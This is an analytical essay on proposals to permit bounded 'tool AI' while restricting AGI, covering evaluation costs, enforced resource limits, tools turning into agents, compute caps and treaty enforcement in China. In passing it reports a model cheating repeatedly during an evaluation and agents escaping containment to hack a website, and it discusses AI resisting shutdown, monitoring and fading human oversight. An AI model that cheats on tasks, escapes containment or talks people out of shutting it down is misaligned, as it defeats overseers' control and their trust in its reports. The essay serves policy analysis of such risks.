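Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a human expert 32 hours. Having two experts attempt each task to set a standard would take at least 3,200 hours, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. A new model might then pass the tasks within months. The makers of a tumour scanner don't have this problem, because the scanner can't attempt most dangerous tasks. As a general system improves, its developer has a harder time demonstrating a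 limit on its abilities, and increasingly has to argue that the system *won't* use an ability it has.

The evidence on whether a general AI system could prove its bounds is mixed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which another AI reviewed the model's reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but the review also found that GPT-5 had cheated many times.

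Even occasional cheating would undermine a safety guarantee. An agent that cheated on 1 percent of its tasks, for example, would probably cheat at least once in 100 tasks. Findings of cheating in tests don't measure the risk of catastrophe, because cheating on a task is usually far less serious and testers may pick situations that encourage it. But they do show that telling an agent to stay within its task is not enough to bound it.

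### Limits that other machines enforce

Limits on money, computation and running time don't depend on the model's good behaviour, so the evidence of cheating is much less relevant to them. A bank can refuse a payment whatever the agent writes to it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers could, without solving the harder problems, build chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a permitted location.

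An agent that cheats may attack such a limit, so the software that enforces it has to be very good. Ordinary barriers can fail, as they did when OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face. The new proofs could help most here by removing the bugs that an agent would exploit, but they would not stop an employee from giving the agent a password if it asked for one.

Resource limits also leave a good deal of danger. An agent limited to $100 and one day of running time could still explain to someone how to grow a pathogen. Preventing that requires a limit on what the model tells people, and nobody can yet prove that a general model will stay within such a limit.

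Whether a general AI system could comply depends on which limits the law requires. If the law required limits only on resources and on a few well-defined actions, such as payments, a careful developer could probably meet it with a general agent, perhaps within a few years. ControlAI's rule covers every capability of concern, and a regulator who applied it strictly would have to reject every leading general model today.

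The Future of Life Institute's standard for AGI is even harder to meet, because it requires a proof that the system will never resist being turned off. An engineer might prove that a switch cuts the power when someone presses it, but proving that the AI will never try to talk that person out of pressing it would require a specification of persuasion and a way to verify the network's weights against it, and nobody has either. Aguirre's demand for numerical guarantees is less strict, since he would accept a well-justified probability. For an AGI, that justification would have to cover situations that no tester has tried, and until researchers can provide it, his rule would also work as a ban.

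## Whether permitted tools could be turned into general AI

A developer can show that a product stays within its bounds when a regulator approves it. Afterwards, customers connect the product to other software, competitors offer versions with fewer restrictions, and researchers learn to train stronger models on fewer chips. A bounded-operation rule would hold back general AI for long only if it kept working despite these changes.

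### What Tegmark means by a tool

Tegmark set out his version of the idea in October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He attacks the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would race to build powerful AI before China. He calls this a suicide race because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone can control it, and both sides would then lose. He wants each country to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use for particular goals, provided it meets national safety standards. AGI would stay off the market, like a drug awaiting approval, until its maker could show how to control it.

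A commenter whom Tegmark called Gordon asked about the old objections that tool AI isn't safer. Tegmark answered that AI without a quantitative guarantee of control wouldn't count as a tool, so releasing it would be illegal. Gordon found this use of the word confusing, because most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing by itself, while Tegmark's definition covers an agent that works independently as long as somebody can control it. Gordon called the plan a "rebrand" of what researchers already knew as safe, aligned or controllable AI, and said it had too little detail to act on.

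Gordon is right about the definition. In a reply to someone else, Tegmark wrote of "powerful yet controllable tool AGI", a phrase that makes sense only if a tool can be fully general. But a law that keeps AI off the market until its maker proves control has the same effect whatever lawmakers call the permitted systems. The definition matters more for what Tegmark can claim about those systems. They may be neither passive nor narrow, so he can't give those traits as reasons they will be safe. Their safety depends entirely on the guarantee of control and on whether it still holds after customers change the product.

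Another participant suggested a definition closer to the ordinary one, in which a program answers a question using only the data it already has and then shuts down. That would exclude nearly every agent, and even a chatbot that searches the web.

A commenter named Tamsin pointed out that a perfectly controlled tool can still help someone build an uncontrolled AI. "A benign superassistant is one query away from outputting world-ending code," Tamsin wrote. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably also ban "fully unrestricted superassistants" but allow more limited assistants that could still be very helpful. He didn't say what the limits should be, and asked Tamsin to propose some.

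This reply widens the ban considerably, because a regulator would have to ask whether people can control a system and also what they could build with it. The second test would especially affect programming assistants, since most of them can also write training code. Applied strictly, it would ban the leading coding agents of 2026, which their makers already use to develop the next models. ControlAI would forbid that use and could leave the assistant on sale, but Tegmark's answer would restrict the product itself.

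*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition. Barnett, who works at MIRI, calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, if it could substantially help people develop another system that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. In August 2026 Barnett considered existing systems safe enough to keep using. A month later Amodei wrote that AI was greatly speeding up the development of its successors, so some of those systems may already have met the second condition.

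A third commenter, Bogdan, asked where o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, would fit. Nobody could give a confident numerical guarantee for it, and developers would no longer be able to argue that later models were too weak to be dangerous. To Bogdan, it seemed a stretch to call it a tool, but abandoning the whole line of development seemed uncompetitive. Tegmark replied to another part of the comment. Four months later, his institute's paper on standards partly answered the question by placing o3, a stronger model of the same kind, in its second tier. Under that tier's rules, OpenAI could have sold o3 after the authorities approved a numerical limit on its risk.

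### Why users prefer agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that a world of tool AIs is unstable because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

The argument about usefulness is that people want results, and advice is a poor substitute. A driver who opens Google Maps would rather be at the destination already. A tool also keeps a human in the process, and the human is often the slowest part. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step took. If human oversight takes up half the time of a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can at most double the speed.

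Keeping a human in the process therefore becomes a bigger competitive disadvantage as AI improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the work and one for a person to approve it. A company that skips the approval saves 10 percent of the time. Once AI does the work a hundred times faster, the work takes about five minutes but the approval still takes an hour. A company that skips the approval then finishes about 12 times faster than a rival that doesn't.

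The human may also contribute less over time. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Someone who approves a long run of good suggestions is likely to stop checking them. A safety case might then still cite the approval step, even though it no longer limits the system.

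Gwern argues that the best agent should be at least as intelligent as the best tool, and more so wherever action helps, because an agent can do everything a tool can by choosing not to act. Actions include choosing which data to study, how long to think about a question, and when to consult a database or run an experiment. For example, doctors who may stop a trial as soon as the result is clear often need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial requires. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

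*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to competition. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the AI itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let the AI carry it out. The tool can recommend this without a hidden motive, and the recommendation may be correct.

One critic of Gwern's essay accepted that people would build agents but thought that tools and agents would specialise. On this view, most of a system's intelligence comes from a very large model that learns to predict existing data, and the agent is a comparatively small addition.

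By 2026 the economic prediction had largely come true. Companies took models that mostly answered questions and gave them browsers, memory and the ability to run code. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they did this because it made business sense and their users wanted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that the software tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are getting longer. The prediction about intelligence has been less accurate. Leading models still learn most of what they know by predicting text, as the critic expected, but much of their skill at programming and science comes from later reinforcement learning.

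None of this happened under a law that restricted agents. Gwern accepts that regulation may slow or stop their adoption, though the pressure to adopt them remains. Rules can hold for decades under such pressure, as in aviation, where regulators still require airlines to carry human pilots. Gwern doubts that these pilots still make flights safer. But inspectors can easily see whether an airliner has pilots, whereas a company can often remove a software agent's approval step by changing a few lines of code, without anyone outside the company noticing.

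Aguirre tries to prevent this by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily modify it to act alone. He concedes in a footnote to Keep The Future Human that it may be hard to make a very general and capable intelligence that people can't easily turn autonomous. He suggests training "myopic" systems with a poor ability to plan, or pure "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either would be a weaker product, since planning is much of what customers pay for. If the concession is right, an expert adviser on every subject would usually fail his test for a passive system even if it never acted, and his rules for AGI would apply to it.

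### General systems made of limited parts

Aguirre hopes people can still have general and highly capable AI through composite systems whose parts are each far from AGI. He cites two earlier designs of this kind, Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture. Such systems take more engineering than one enormous neural network, but he hopes compute caps will make them the practical choice as well as the safer one.

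Tegmark expects danger from a rather similar machine. In *The Hopium Wars*, he predicts that the first AGI will be a "hybrid scaffolded system", in which a language model works with long-term memory, databases and programs that run code. He calls research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He and Aguirre differ less than this suggests, because Aguirre wants components that people can monitor and understand, while Tegmark is describing what companies build in a hurry. But a regulator would need a way to tell a safe composite from a dangerous one.

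Some limits on individual components also limit the whole system. Ten agents that can each spend $100 a day can spend at most $1,000 a day together. Computation adds up in the same way, and Aguirre applies his speed cap to the whole system of connected networks and other software. If only one component has an internet connection and a verified filter checks everything it sends, the other components can't get around the filter by cooperating.

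Combining tools can produce abilities that none of them has alone. Suppose one tool breaks a project into steps, another writes code for a step, and a third runs the code and reports any errors. Each runs only when a person uses it. A short program that passes each tool's output to the next, and then starts again, turns them into an agent that can work for days. The autonomy comes from connecting the tools, which gain no new abilities themselves.

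Generality is harder to produce by combining narrow tools. A collection of such tools meets Aguirre's test of generality only if it also succeeds at tasks for which nobody trained it. This would require a coordinator that could understand an unfamiliar request, choose suitable tools and combine them. The coordinator would probably already be a general model, so a regulator who examined only the specialised tools would miss the most important component.

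Limits on information can also fail when someone combines the outputs of different tools. One program might release patients' names and appointment times but no medical details. Another might list which clinic uses which room at what hour. Both keep to their specifications, yet someone with both outputs can work out who is seeing a cancer specialist. A safety case for either program would have to account for what other programs reveal.

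Aguirre wants people to be able to follow the messages between components, even if the components could communicate more efficiently in ways people can't read. As with the approval step, no person could keep up if the components exchanged thousands of messages a minute, and a company that insisted on human review would lose the benefit of automation. A company would probably use another AI to monitor the messages instead, and would then need evidence that the monitor works.

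A company that combines tools into one system can prepare a safety case for the whole system. But if a customer connects three approved tools from three companies, nobody has made a safety case for the combination. ControlAI's licence for applications would cover a business that sold the combined system but is unlikely to cover a person who used it at home, and Aguirre's strict liability exempts end users. Lawmakers could treat whoever connects the tools as a developer, but they would then be requiring safety cases from a great many ordinary businesses.

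### How compute caps lose their force

Tamsin's superassistant could write code, but training a powerful general model also takes a lot of computation. Compute caps would therefore still restrict someone who had all the necessary code, though the caps become weaker every year as algorithms improve.

Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, he writes, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long". At that rate, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would in five years allow the same performance as about 10²⁹ FLOP does today, since 2.5⁵ is about 98.

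Most estimates for language models are higher. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly fall of 2 to 6 times, from a 2024 study whose central figure was about 2.8. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a yearly fall of several times, "possibly even ten times or more". The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training computation so far. That figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

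| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Basis | What 10²⁷ FLOP would be worth after five years, in today's FLOP | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP does what 10²⁷ does today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Image recognition, cited by Aguirre | 10²⁹ | 5 years |
| 3 times | Close to the central estimate for language models | 2 × 10²⁹ | 4 years |
| 6 times | Top of the range in *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8 × 10³⁰ | 2 years and 7 months |
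| 10 times | Possible, according to Epoch AI | 10³² | 2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI's high estimate | 8 × 10³⁵ | 14 months |

The five-year figures in the last rows are only illustrative, since such rapid progress may not last. Some of that progress may come from models that learn from the output of larger ones. Aguirre's accounting rule would count the larger model's computation toward the smaller model's total, so his cap might erode more slowly than MIRI's estimate implies.

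Even the threefold rate changes who could build a powerful model. Aguirre's $5 million cluster of a hundred B200 chips would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. After five years of threefold annual improvement, training an equally capable model would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which those chips could perform in seven weeks. Chips also get about 1.3 times cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given ability nearly fourfold each year, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

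The speed cap has the same weakness. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open models to estimate that algorithms for running AI become about three times as efficient each year. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would therefore allow faster or more capable systems every year.

Aguirre replies that the caps are "adjustable as appropriate". To keep pace with a threefold annual improvement, an agency would have to cut the training cap to a third each year, and after five years it would be about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated training computation. The cuts would also affect narrow AI. A protein model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would be legal for the first two years and illegal in the third, unless its own methods had improved or the agency granted an exemption. Aguirre admits that computation may eventually become largely irrelevant, and that governments would then need detailed rules about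 risk or capability instead. Regulators would then depend on the safety cases that the caps were meant to back up. He still thinks the caps would gain valuable time.

A lower cap also does nothing about models that already exist. Barnett points out that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. The agency would have to lower the cap before anyone trained a dangerous model, and Barnett warns that it may get no clear signal beforehand.

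Some evidence suggests that a cap would itself slow the erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to a new network design, the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale, so much of the measured progress may be a result of larger training runs, which a cap would prevent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that researchers also needed large amounts of computation to develop and test the biggest advances. This is encouraging for Aguirre's plan, but his cap is high enough to allow very large experiments.

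Permitted tools could also speed up the erosion of caps on computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes algorithmic progress as largely ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. An assistant could weaken a cap just by helping researchers make training more efficient, until a legal amount of computation is enough for AGI. ControlAI's ban on AI improving AI addresses this directly. Aguirre says in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously. That rule would not stop a human researcher with a good assistant. Barnett concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

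### Enforcing the plan in China

Every country with major AI companies would need a regulator able to keep up with these changes, or developers could move to a country without one. A study entered in Apart Research's 2025 competition considers how ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, might fail in China even after the government had signed a treaty.

The plan relies on regulators who are independent of politicians. In China, regulators face pressure from the central government, local governments and companies, and the study describes AI enforcement there as a series of uneven campaigns that follow the state's priorities. A regulator might begin by overlooking a minor omission in a company's report and end by ignoring a dangerous project. This is a particular problem for a bounds rule because judging a safety case requires more discretion than counting chips, so a regulator under pressure could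 more easily approve a general system as a tool.

The study recommends aiming for competence and transparency, since real independence is unlikely. Its model is China's civil nuclear industry, where national agencies answer to ministries led by the Communist Party but also work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Local officials may also protect companies that bring their region investment and prestige. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The study suggests similar central inspections for AI, and international help with equipment and training, which would also let outsiders see what local officials were doing.

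Companies might evade the size limits by splitting a large project into parts that each fall below the threshold, or by using chips that no authority tracks. According to the study, such evasion would meet little resistance inside the companies because their internal oversight is often weak. The study proposes security features in chips, training records that inspectors can check, and a role for the existing Party committees inside technology firms.

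The last danger is that China might comply at first and leave the treaty later. It has a good deal to lose by breaking the treaty while it depends on foreign chips, but it will have less to lose once it can make its own. The study criticises *A Narrow Path* for leaving this problem to Phase 1, after countries have adopted the first set of rules. It recommends trade restrictions for countries that leave and rewards for those that stay, such as access to advanced chips, senior roles in the GUARD laboratory and a share of the profits from any safe AGI.

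These are arguments from precedent, written for a short competition, and the precedents are mixed. The pollution case shows that Beijing can overrule local officials when it wants to. But stronger central control would not protect the treaty if the central government itself decided to break it, because the inspectors who had exposed local cheating could then help hide a national project. The study applies the same reasoning to the United States, which is already more self-sufficient than China and so has less to lose by leaving.
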